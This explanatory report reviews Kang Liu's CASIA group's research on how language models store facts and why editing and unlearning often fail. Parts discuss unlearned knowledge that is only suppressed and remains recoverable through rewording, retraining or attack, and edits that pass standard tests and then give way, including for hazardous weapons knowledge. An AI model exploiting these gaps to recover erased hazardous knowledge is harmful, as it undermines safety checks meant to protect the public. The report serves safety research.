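# What Kang Liu's research implies for editing and erasing knowledge in language models

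## Kang Liu's research and how editing and unlearning work

A large language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers don't choose where each fact is stored, so they can't simply look one up and correct it. Knowledge editing means changing what a trained model outputs about a particular fact while leaving its other knowledge alone. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. Both could let developers avoid retraining a model from scratch. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, list knowledge editing among the ways such research might make AI safer.

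Kang Liu (刘康) works on natural language processing at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in Beijing. He has co-authored a series of papers on how language models store facts and why attempts to change or remove those facts often fail.

### The group and its papers

Liu received his doctorate from the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences, in 2010 and has been a full researcher there since November 2019, according to the institute. His earlier papers dealt largely with extracting facts from text and with knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as triples such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). His later work on language models mostly treats knowledge as triples too. His name is common, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Kang Liu 0001* to distinguish him from at least eight namesakes. Kangwei Liu, a co-author of the editing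 toolkit EasyEdit from Ningyu Zhang's group at Zhejiang University, is a different person.

"Kang Liu's research" here means the work of a group in which Liu is one of the senior members. His regular co-authors are Jun Zhao, who joined the institute in 2002, and two younger colleagues, Yubo Chen and Pengfei Cao. Students usually lead the papers. Yuheng Chen, first author of four of the papers below, joined the institute as a master's student in 2022, according to Underline's *Chen Yuheng*. Zhao is often listed last, the usual place for the senior author, and Liu is listed last on a few papers.

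The main papers on editing and unlearning appeared in the order below. Conference dates up to mid-2025 come from Jun Zhao's staff page at the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (*赵军*), and later dates come from the ACL Anthology's page *Kang Liu*.

- August 2023: Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, described separate groups of neurons that can each express the same fact.
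- 2024: Zhuoran Jin led *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, on attention heads, and *RWKU*, a benchmark for unlearning. Chenhui Hu led *WilKE*, on making many edits in a row, and Yifan Wei led *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*
- Early 2025: Hu's *Knowledge in Superposition* gave a mathematical account of why repeated edits fail. Hongbang Yuan's *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* put unlearned models under attack. Yuheng Chen's *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?* and Xiusheng Huang's *Capability Localization* questioned whether single facts have a fixed location.
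- Mid-2025: Jiakuan Xie's *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* examined edits that pass the usual tests and then give way. Yuheng Chen led two more papers on neurons, and Chenlong Zhang led *RULE*, an unlearning method.
- Late 2025 and 2026: Yang Zhou's *M2Edit* took editing to models that also handle images. Jinhui Chen led a paper on teaching a model new tasks while confining the changes to selected neurons.

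The closest thing to an overview with Liu's name on it is *Knowledge Analysis, Extraction and Enhancement in Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023), which outlines a 90-minute tutorial for a conference in Harbin, with 40 minutes on probing, locating and editing knowledge. Yubo Chen was the speaker and Liu a contributor. The outline noted that editing covered few types of knowledge and handled continual updates badly, but it came before nearly all of the group's own results. *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is a survey of a different subject. *Know-MRI* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) combines eleven techniques for inspecting models in one tool but does not try to reconcile what the group had found with them. No talk, interview or survey in which Liu draws the later results together has been found in Chinese or English. The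 synthesis in this report is therefore an interpretation of the papers, and Liu may not share it.

### How a model recalls a fact

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts.

The first part consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. When the model reads "The capital of Ireland is", a head working at the last word can fetch what earlier layers have computed about "Ireland". The second part, the feed-forward layer, then processes each position separately. It compares the vector at that position with several thousand stored patterns, one for each of its units, or neurons. A good match gives the neuron a high activation. Each neuron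 also has an output vector of its own, and the layer adds these up in proportion to the activations:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for input $x$ and $v_i$ is its output vector. This makes the layer look like a memory in which a pattern (the key) retrieves a content (the value). Chen, in the slides *Knowledge Localization*, gives the example of a layer that recognises "stay with you for a" and raises the probability of "while". If phrases can work like this, perhaps facts can too.

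A knowledge neuron is a feed-forward unit whose activation strongly affects the probability of a correct factual answer. Researchers find such neurons by attribution, a way of dividing the credit for an answer among the units. Take the question "The capital of Ireland is ___" and one neuron. Set the neuron to a baseline value that carries little information, then raise it in small steps to the value it actually takes for this question. At each step, measure how steeply the probability of "Dublin" changes with the neuron's activation. The attribution score adds up those slopes:

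$$\mathrm{Attr}(w)=(\bar w-w')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(w'+\alpha(\bar w-w')\big)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the probability of the correct answer, $\bar w$ is the neuron's actual activation and $w'$ is the baseline. Since only this neuron's activation changes, the score equals the increase in $F$ when the activation goes from $w'$ to $\bar w$. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.50 with the neuron at baseline and 0.62 with it at its actual activation, the score is 0.12. Neurons that score above a threshold count as the knowledge neurons for that question.

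The result of this procedure depends on the choice of baseline and threshold. Earlier work typically used a baseline of zero, whereas Chen and colleagues blank out the words of the question in turn and use the resulting activations. The threshold is a matter of judgment, and a lower one gives a longer list of neurons. Researchers then check the list by suppressing or amplifying those neurons and seeing whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues divide the change in probability for the target fact by the change for a randomly chosen fact of another type. A high ratio means the neurons matter for the target fact in particular.

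Causal tracing, a method from Kevin Meng and colleagues, locates facts by intervening on a model's activations. The experimenter runs the model normally and records every activation, then runs it again with a corrupted input that makes it lose the right answer. The experimenter then restores one recorded activation at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Chen presents this as stronger evidence than attribution, which on its own is closer to a correlation. The results suggested that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store facts and that attention carries them to the output. But *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also cites studies in which attention heads encode particular kinds of knowledge, so editing only the feed-forward layers may miss part of the mechanism.

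### Editing one fact

Locate-then-edit methods first find the parameters thought to hold a fact, then alter them. Chen and colleagues use the example of a model that gives Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, when the capital is Dodoma.

The editor writes the fact as a triple, (Tanzania, capital, Dar es Salaam), and turns it into a sentence for the model to complete, "The capital of Tanzania is ___". The editor then uses attribution or causal tracing to pick out some neurons or a layer. The original knowledge-neuron method, from Damai Dai and colleagues, subtracts the vector for the old answer from the chosen neurons' output vectors and adds the vector for the new one. ROME, which Meng and colleagues built on causal tracing, changes a whole feed-forward matrix. It computes the key that "Tanzania" produces in the chosen layer, searches for a value that would make the model answer "Dodoma",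 and then solves for a change to the matrix that links this key to this value while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible.

Finally, the editor tests the result, usually with three measures. Success on the edited question, which many papers call reliability, means that the model now completes "The capital of Tanzania is" with "Dodoma". Generalization means that the edit also works for rewordings, such as "Which city is Tanzania's capital?" Locality means that unrelated answers stay the same, so the model still names Nairobi as Kenya's capital. Chen adds perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It rises when an edit has damaged the model's general command of language, and in bad cases the model gets stuck repeating itself.

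These measures trade off against each other. An edit that changes very few parameters may fail on rewordings, while one that changes many may damage other facts. The scores also depend on the questions used to test the edit. A generalization score of 95% means that the edit held for 95% of the rewordings in the test, and a locality score based on randomly chosen facts can miss damage to closely related ones.

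### Unlearning as two losses

An edit has a new answer to aim for. Unlearning usually has none, and its target may be everything a model has learned about a person or a subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, write the common approach as the minimisation of a sum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

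Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. The first term is the loss on the forget set $D_f$, the material to remove, and it falls as the model gets worse at producing that material. The second is the loss on the retain set $D_r$, the material to keep, and it falls as the model gets better at producing that material. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. In gradient ascent, the most direct version, the developer reverses the ordinary training update on the forget set, so that each step makes the original text less likely. Too much of this can wreck the model's behaviour on everything else, which the retain term is meant to prevent.

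The formula assumes that someone can supply the forget set and the retain set. Zhang and colleagues object that nobody can list all the training texts behind a model's knowledge of, say, Stephen King, which include interviews, reviews, film credits and passing remarks. The forget set is only a sample of this larger, unobservable collection, so the model may unlearn the sample and still answer questions using what it learned from the rest. The retain set is in principle everything outside the larger collection, so nobody can tell which documents belong in it either.

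Their own method avoids part of this by training the model to refuse. It rewards a refusal when the question concerns King, and an ordinary answer when the same question concerns J.K. Rowling. This contrast trains the model to limit its refusals to King. Part of the reward is for mentioning King by name, so that the model can still recognize what it is supposed to have forgotten. Because the reward depends only on what the model writes, a model could earn the full reward and still hold all its knowledge of King.

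Suppression stops a model from expressing knowledge it still holds, while removal leaves nothing to recover. Suppression may be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to stop discussing a certain author. It is a much weaker guarantee against someone determined to extract the knowledge, especially if they have a copy of the model and can retrain it.

### From capitals to dangerous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Erasing it requires more precision than updating an outdated fact, for two reasons.

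The first is that erasure can fail if even one way of getting the answer remains. Suppose an edit holds for 99 of 100 ways of asking a question. If the question is about Tanzania's capital, this is a fine result, because perhaps one user in a hundred gets the old answer and can look up the right one. If it is about making a toxin, a person with bad intentions can try all hundred wordings and needs only one to work. An average over rewordings is therefore a sensible score for the question about the capital, but the toxin question has to be scored by the worst case over everything an attacker might try, including wordings that no tester wrote down.

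The other reason is that dangerous material overlaps with useful science that the model should retain. For example, vaccine developers also use the methods for growing and modifying a virus. Checking that the model still knows Kenya's capital reveals almost nothing about whether an edit has damaged its knowledge of virology. The test has to use the legitimate knowledge closest to what was removed, which is also where a developer will struggle to decide what to remove and what to keep. Zhang and colleagues point out that one cannot tell whether a model learned two pieces of knowledge together or separately. Even if an edit removes only the dangerous knowledge, the removal might not last, because a capable model could work out some of what it lost from the science it kept.

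The CASIA papers bear on these problems only indirectly. Their experiments mostly use ordinary facts, such as capitals, office-holders and famous people, in open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues worked with multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, and the main experiments in *RULE* used Llama models of 8 billion parameters. Chen had good reason to choose triples, since they make knowledge easy to count and compare. But a recipe for a pathogen is a procedure with many steps rather than a triple. Much of it is tacit or shared with harmless work, and questions about it rarely have a one-word answer. Benchmarks such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber topics, are closer to the subject but still test knowledge of it one question at a time.

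Applying the CASIA results to hazardous knowledge is therefore an inference, and such knowledge could be easier or harder to remove than the results suggest. Famous facts appear in training data in many wordings, which may be why a model has several ways of retrieving them. A specialised procedure that appears in only a few documents might have fewer and be easier to remove. It might instead be harder to remove because many of its parts also belong to knowledge that the developer wants to keep. The second possibility seems more worrying, but experiments on capitals and mayors cannot show which is correct.

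## What interventions on neurons and attention heads show about where facts are stored

The idea that a model may have several ways of retrieving a fact comes from experiments in which the CASIA group switched off neurons and measured the effect on the answer. If a fact depended on one small set of neurons, switching them off would remove the answer, and a developer could erase the fact by finding and deleting them.

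### Backup sets of neurons

Chen and colleagues first reported degenerate knowledge neurons in their work on multilingual models. They located the knowledge neurons for a question, suppressed them one at a time, and kept those whose suppression barely changed the probability of the right answer. When they then suppressed these neurons in pairs, some pairs greatly reduced that probability, even though neither neuron had much effect alone. They stopped at pairs because the number of possible groups doubles with every extra neuron.

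Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, removed that limit and switched to GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B. They counted two neurons as close if a large connection weight linked them, grouped neurons within a set distance of each other, and gradually increased that distance. They kept a group if it stayed the same over a wide range of distances and if activating it was enough to give the right answer a high probability.

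They then suppressed these groups in every possible combination. In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's groups cut the probability of the right answer by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them cut it by 55.6%. If "Dublin" started at 0.60, it would fall to about 0.54 with some groups suppressed and about 0.27 with all of them. When the researchers grouped the neurons with k-means, a standard clustering method, the two figures were 34.4% and 38.9%, so the contrast depends on how the neurons are grouped. Part of it comes from the selection procedure, which keeps only groups that can express the fact alone. Even full suppression left more than two-fifths of the original probability, which may be enough for "Dublin" to remain the model's top answer.

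Deleting one group therefore does not necessarily delete the fact. Deleting all of them could impair the model's recall of other facts, because degenerate groups, unlike merely redundant ones, may each help to express other facts too. The groups also seem to be useful in other ways. Suppressing them made the models worse at answering questions with missing or altered characters, and when the researchers trained the models on new facts, the parameters that changed overlapped heavily with the same groups.

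### Different wordings, different neurons

An editor might still hope to list all the neurons for a fact and remove them together. In *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?*, Chen and four co-authors, including Liu, asked whether that list stays the same when someone rewords the question. They took 27,610 facts of 36 types from ParaRel, a dataset that supplies several wordings for each type of fact, and tested GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They located neurons for each wording with three attribution methods: the original one from Damai Dai and colleagues, one from Joseph Enguehard, and their own. Then they computed a consistency score for each fact:

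$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

They called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. By all three methods, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. For example, two questions about Christoph Ahlhaus's position as mayor activated different neurons, while two about Suleiman I's position as shah activated much the same ones.

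Chen's explanation is query localization, the idea that for many facts, the neurons involved depend on the question's wording and attention selects them. To test attention's role, the researchers weakened the strongest attention scores for a question. The activations of that question's knowledge neurons fell and the right answer became less likely, while the activations of neurons for other wordings and of randomly chosen neurons changed little.

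The researchers also tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the chosen neurons to zero. These are the results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B:

| Neurons erased | Success on original question | Success on rewordings | Locality | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for any wording (the union) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
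| Consistency-aware selection | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons identified for one wording of a question had almost no effect on the model's answers to rewordings, while erasing those identified for any of the wordings changed these answers but badly damaged the model. The consistency-aware method scores each neuron by its average activation across the wordings, minus a penalty for how much that activation varies, and erases only the neurons with high scores. It kept most of the effect on rewordings and did a small fraction of the damage.

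It is less clear that these neurons store the facts. Success on the original question was only about 0.35, even though the researchers had chosen the neurons for their effect on that question. Either most of what produces the answer lies elsewhere, or the model can make up for the loss. Even the facts classed as "consistent" had low consistency scores in LLaMA3-8B, averaging between 0.16 and 0.19, so more than four-fifths of their neurons turned up for only one wording.

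Noise in the localization methods could explain a good deal of this. ParaRel has about nine wordings for each type of fact. Suppose every wording uses the same ten neurons, but for each wording the method also picks ten wrong neurons, never the same ones twice. The nine lists then contain 100 different neurons, of which ten appear more than once, so the score is 0.1. A fact with a perfectly stable location would score at the threshold for inconsistency because half of each list was wrong.

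But noise probably isn't the whole explanation. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed or amplified the combined neurons for all the other wordings of a question. If every wording used the same core neurons, this combined set would affect the answer about as much as the question's own neurons. For inconsistent facts, it had considerably less effect. The erasure scores also suggest that wording matters. For consistent facts, erasing one question's neurons scored 0.28 on that question and 0.30 on rewordings, so the effect carried over fully. For inconsistent facts, the effect on rewordings almost vanished. The 77% figure, however, depends heavily on the method and the threshold.

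### Heads that choose between memory and context

Chen's editing method changes only feed-forward neurons, although attention has an equal role in the theory. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, intervened on attention. They gave models a false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They used only questions that the models could answer correctly on their own, so a model could answer "Paris" from its parameters or "Rome" from the prompt.

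Kang Liu and colleagues blocked parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in turn to trace how the models form an answer. Early feed-forward layers add information about the words in the prompt. Attention then moves information about the question to the last position in the prompt. In later layers, some attention heads, called memory heads, retrieve an answer from the model's parameters, while others, called context heads, copy one from the prompt.

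Their pruning method, PH3, scores each head by path patching. The researchers run the model on the normal prompt, then on a corrupted one in which, for example, an unknown-word token replaces "Rome". They then rerun the normal prompt with one head's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head held fixed. The head's score is the change in how likely the model is to answer "Rome" rather than "Paris". They set the output of the top context heads to zero to make the model rely on its memory, or that of the memory heads to make it rely on the prompt.

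Pruning attention heads raised the average share of answers from memory across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%, depending on which heads were removed. Heads chosen using facts about capitals also worked for other types of fact, though unevenly. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of answers from memory rose from 30.9% to 90.5% on questions about which continent a place is in. In GPT-2 XL, it rose only from 37.2% to 50.9% on a dataset about countries.

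None of these interventions erases a fact. PH3 updates no parameters, and the same model can be pushed towards either answer, so "Paris" must still be available when the model outputs "Rome". Pruning the memory heads suppresses "Paris" by changing which answer the model outputs. Switching those heads back on would bring "Paris" back. Even in a copy of the model without them, the feed-forward layers would be unchanged, and retraining might enable other heads to use what those layers store. The group later found a related problem in editing, where some attention heads restore the old answer after an edit. Jin and colleagues caution that they had not explored how pruning affects a model's other abilities.

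### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Researchers using locate-then-edit methods have often located a fact in a model, edited that location, and treated the changed answer as evidence that the fact was stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already recalled correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to the answer, then used ROME to edit the fact at nine different layers. If facts were stored where tracing located them, edits would work best at those layers.

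Edits were not more successful where tracing effects were stronger. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variance for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance.

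They suggest that information builds up across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is a problem for erasure because an edit that overrides a fact may leave the original in place.

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same methods to grammar. They searched BERT for neurons behind the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. By the usual measures, this grammatical choice was as well localized as a fact. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which is not plural but tends to appear before plural nouns. Across their grammar tests, editing the neurons changed at most 5.2%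 of the model's choices. They conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use that do not amount to knowledge.

They also tested the effects of ROME edits. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This is a weak objection, since the edit did not include the claim that Rome was no longer Italy's capital. A stronger one is that the edited model still linked Ottawa to Canada when the prompt began with "Ottawa is the capital of". Another edit made the model send a person with a toothache to a lawyer, but it still sent a person with "tooth pain" to a dentist. The old association survived under a different wording, as query localization would also predict.

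Chen and co-authors reply that such critics point out problems with knowledge neurons without explaining them, or give up on the idea too soon. They think localization should be revised to account for wording and attention, and that neurons remain the most natural unit to study because they are easy to manipulate. This reply addresses Niu's criticism better than Hase's. Hase and colleagues traced and edited each fact with the same prompt, so differences in wording cannot explain why the tracing and editing results failed to match. Backup routes might explain the mismatch, since a model with several of them could be edited successfully at many points.

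The group has also changed its position on neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Knowledge Microscope* that features are better units of analysis than neurons. Features are components extracted from the model's activations by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as expected if a layer stores more items than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition.

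### Circuits instead of neurons

Barez and colleagues point out that knowing which part of a model matters does not explain how the model produces a behaviour. That requires tracing how the parts work together, which Ningyu Zhang's group at Zhejiang University does in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), by Yunzhi Yao, Zhang and colleagues. The paper treats attention heads and feed-forward layers as nodes in a network. The researchers remove each connection whose loss barely affects the answer, and the remaining connections form the knowledge circuit for that fact. To see what a node contributes, they convert its output directly into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. They then run the circuit by itself and check whether the right answer is among its top ten predictions.

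This approach includes the attention heads that neuron-based methods leave out, and it fits the evidence that recall takes several steps. But a circuit is harder to target for erasure because it contains many parts, which may also serve other facts. Finding one circuit that is sufficient to produce an answer also doesn't rule out another that could produce it.

### Facts and capabilities

In *Capability Localization*, another CASIA paper, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that single facts cannot be localized to neurons, layers or circuits. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o reword each one four times, and compared the locations found in GPT-J for the different wordings. The paper reports the overlaps inconsistently. Its introduction gives 27.5% for neurons, 37.3% for layers and 32.7% for circuits, while its results section gives 37.3%, 32.7% and 7.2%. In both sets of figures, the locations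 mostly differed between wordings of the same fact.

The comparison with random neurons is more damaging. Doubling the activations of the located neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 85.1% of questions, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Setting the located neurons to zero lowered the probability for 72.4% of questions, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. These figures count only the direction of each change, so the located neurons might still have had larger effects. Even so, this is a poor result for a method meant to find the neurons that matter. Circuits did little better, ranking the right answer first only 12.3% of the time.

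Huang and colleagues then averaged attribution scores over whole datasets, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and selected neurons with extreme averages. They report a neuron overlap of 96.42% on GSM8K and conclude that capabilities can be localized but individual facts cannot. The comparison isn't quite fair, because averaging over many problems removes much of the noise in attribution, while each fact had to be located from a single question. Chen's consistency-aware method, which averages over wordings, also worked much better than a list of neurons from one wording. Some of the difference between facts and capabilities may therefore come from the amount of data used to locate them.

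Later work by another group supports the positive half of the claim, though for attention heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random sets of heads, measured the model's accuracy each time, and used regression to identify the heads that mattered. Removing five of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut accuracy on GSM8K by about 41 percentage points and general performance by only one. The heads were necessary but not sufficient, since a model that kept little else did badly.

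A capability isn't simply located in such heads, though, and removing heads can also strengthen a capability. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) used one set of questions to choose up to three heads to remove, then tested the pruned model on another set. Accuracy rose by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points in all twelve combinations of model and task they report. They also prove that, in a simplified model trained on two conflicting tasks, training can concentrate the conflict in one head, so that removing that head helps one task and harms the other. A developer who prunes heads to weaken a dangerous skill would need to check that no other dangerous skill had improved.

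Whether these results help with hazardous knowledge depends on whether a hazardous domain is more like a fact or a capability. Bair and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, by applying their method to the multiple-choice questions in WMDP. In Llama 3.1 8B they found only weak localization, with overlap between biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and no method they tried lowered WMDP scores much. In the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, removing a single head lowered scores to near chance on both WMDP and MMLU, a general-knowledge test in the same format, but left other abilities intact. The model seems to have used that head for multiple-choice questions about knowledge in general. To a developer who looked only at WMDP, this would have looked like successful unlearning, but the model may only have lost the ability to pick the right letter.

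So hazardous knowledge, at least as WMDP measures it, looks more like a large collection of facts than like the ability to do arithmetic. Misuse also takes skills, such as writing working code or finding out why an experiment failed. These may be easier to localize, but legitimate users need them too. Removing five code heads from Qwen 2.5 7B cut its score on ordinary programming problems by about 35 percentage points, which would make the model as much worse at fixing a website as at writing malware.

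## What the mathematics of repeated editing predicts and how editing methods have responded

A developer who corrects facts in a model will have to do it many times, but early locate-then-edit methods such as ROME and its successor MEMIT make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of consecutive edits. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) traces this failure to the way a layer stores facts.

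### The formula for one edit

The last step in a feed-forward layer multiplies the neurons' activations by a matrix $W$. In ROME, the activations at the last token of a subject such as "Tanzania" are the key $k$, and $Wk$ is the value stored under it. An edit replaces $W$ with a matrix $\hat W$ that gives the edited key $k_e$ a new value $v_e$. If $K$ holds the other keys and $V$ their values, ROME minimises the disturbance to them, $\|\hat W K-V\|$, subject to $\hat W k_e=v_e$. The solution is:

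$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_e-Wk_e)\,(C^{-1}k_e)^\top}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e},\qquad C=KK^\top$$

The difference $v_e-Wk_e$ is the change the edit makes to the target's value. The matrix $C$ records how keys vary together. Nobody has a complete list of a model's keys, so editors estimate $C$ from activations on Wikipedia text.

Hu and colleagues say that MEMIT uses the same formula as ROME, which is nearly right. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Bingqing Liu, Wei Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that ROME must match the new value exactly, while MEMIT balances errors on the new fact against errors on the old ones. For one edit to one layer, with both kinds of error weighted equally, MEMIT's update is ROME's multiplied by $q/(1+q)$, where $q=k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e$. It is smaller but has the same direction, so what follows applies to both methods.

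### From one edit to many

After $n$ edits, the matrix is the original $W_0$ plus $n$ updates. Multiplying it by the key of some other fact $j$ shows how far the edits have moved that fact's value:

$$\Delta_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_i,k_j)\,\delta_i,\qquad p(k_i,k_j)=\frac{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}$$

Here $\delta_i=v_i-W_{i-1}k_i$ is the change made by edit $i$, and $\Delta_j$ is the interference with fact $j$. If fact $j$ is an earlier edit, the sum includes only the edits after it, so the oldest edits accumulate the most interference.

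The coefficient $p$ measures how much two keys overlap after whitening, which rescales the space so that keys vary equally and independently in every direction. It equals the dot product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the edited one. Without whitening, features common to most keys would make almost any two look similar.

Suppose two facts have the whitened keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are invented numbers. Their overlap is 0.6, so editing the first fact also changes the second fact's value by 0.6 times as much. The edit does not change the value of a fact with the key (0, 1), because that key is at right angles to the edited fact's key.

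Editing is therefore lossless only if all the keys are at right angles to each other. Superposition makes this impossible because there are more facts than dimensions. Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails.

### How fast interference grows

They also write that interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends to infinity. Linear growth depends on whether the edits' effects tend to point the same way. Suppose 1,000 edits of equal size each have an overlap of 0.01 with fact $j$, which is about what one would expect of random directions in 10,000 dimensions. If all the effects point the same way, they add up to 10 times the change made by one edit. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3 times one change ($0.01\times\sqrt{1000}$). Interference would reach the size of one full change after 100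 edits in the aligned case and about 10,000 in the random one.

Hu and colleagues found that overlaps average zero, which favours the random case. Linear growth is then the worst case, and we should normally expect slower growth. Bingqing Liu and colleagues also present linear growth as the worst case, proving that the weights grow at most linearly under methods that ignore earlier edits.

But there are two reasons not to rely on cancellation. First, Hu and colleagues show the distribution of overlaps on a density plot, where an average of 0.001 would be hard to tell from zero, yet over 10,000 edits it would add up to 10 full changes. Second, the edits depend on each other. Since $\delta_i$ contains $W_{i-1}$, edit 500 has to undo what the first 499 did to its target. More interference requires larger corrections, which cause more interference, and this feedback could make a model collapse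 faster than linear growth would. When Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it forgot them, which confirms that damage accumulates but doesn't establish that it grows linearly.

### Overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues measured overlap between 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. They took the facts from CounterFact, a standard editing dataset, and kept only those that every model could complete correctly. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of large ones.

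Larger models had less overlap, judging by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values sit near the average and a few lie far from it. Kurtosis tended to rise with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. It is an indirect measure, since doubling every overlap would leave it unchanged, but the largest overlaps in the first layer also suggest that larger models have less overlap. The top 20 are all at least 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, while in GPT-J 14 are 1.00 and the next is 0.13.

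The best-known example is a pair of Russian writers, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Their overlap in the first layer ranges from 0.87 to 1.00, depending on the model and on which of the two is edited. Hu and colleagues infer that the model links the two, so that editing this layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. They attribute such overlaps to closely related knowledge.

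Spelling seems a more likely explanation. The keys come from the last token of each name, and both names end in "ovsky". In GPT-J, the first feed-forward layer processes each token before attention has added any context, so names with the same last token have identical keys. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also have an overlap of 1.00 in that layer, and the next pair on the list is "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000". ROME normally edits GPT-J several layers later, where the keys contain more context, so these examples are weak evidence about the damage from a typical edit.

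The derivation is sound, but it covers only one kind of update to one matrix, not methods that store edits elsewhere or compute updates differently. It also does not predict the model's answers, because later layers process the shifted value further. "Nairobi" can remain the top answer for Kenya even if its value has moved a little, so an edit can be adequate without being lossless.

### Protecting other facts

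If the trouble comes from overlap with facts that should stay the same, an editor can remove the overlapping part of each update. *AlphaEdit* (2024), by Junfeng Fang, Houcheng Jiang and colleagues, collects keys $K_0$ for the knowledge to protect and uses a matrix $P$ to project each update $\Delta$ onto their null space, the directions at right angles to all of them. Then $\Delta P K_0=0$, so the protected facts keep their values however many edits follow. AlphaEdit also accounts for the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits disturb the earlier ones less.

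Protecting some facts can make an edit disturb others more, as the same invented keys illustrate. Suppose (1, 0) is protected and the editor wants to change the fact at (0.6, 0.8). The edit can use only the second component, so the update along it has to be 1.25 times the desired change to take full effect. The protected fact doesn't move, but an unprotected fact at (0, 1) moves by 1.25 times the desired change, compared with 0.8 times under ROME. The more an editor protects, the fewer directions are left for edits and the more those edits may disturb everything else. In practice, keys from ordinary text vary at least slightly in every direction, so AlphaEdit has to treat the directions in which they vary least as free.

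If the key for a hazardous fact lies entirely within the space of the protected science, the projection reduces the edit to zero. Protecting virology would then be incompatible with erasing part of it, at least in that layer. The CASIA group later found that AlphaEdit's edits can also fail when certain text precedes the question.

### Editing as an engineering problem

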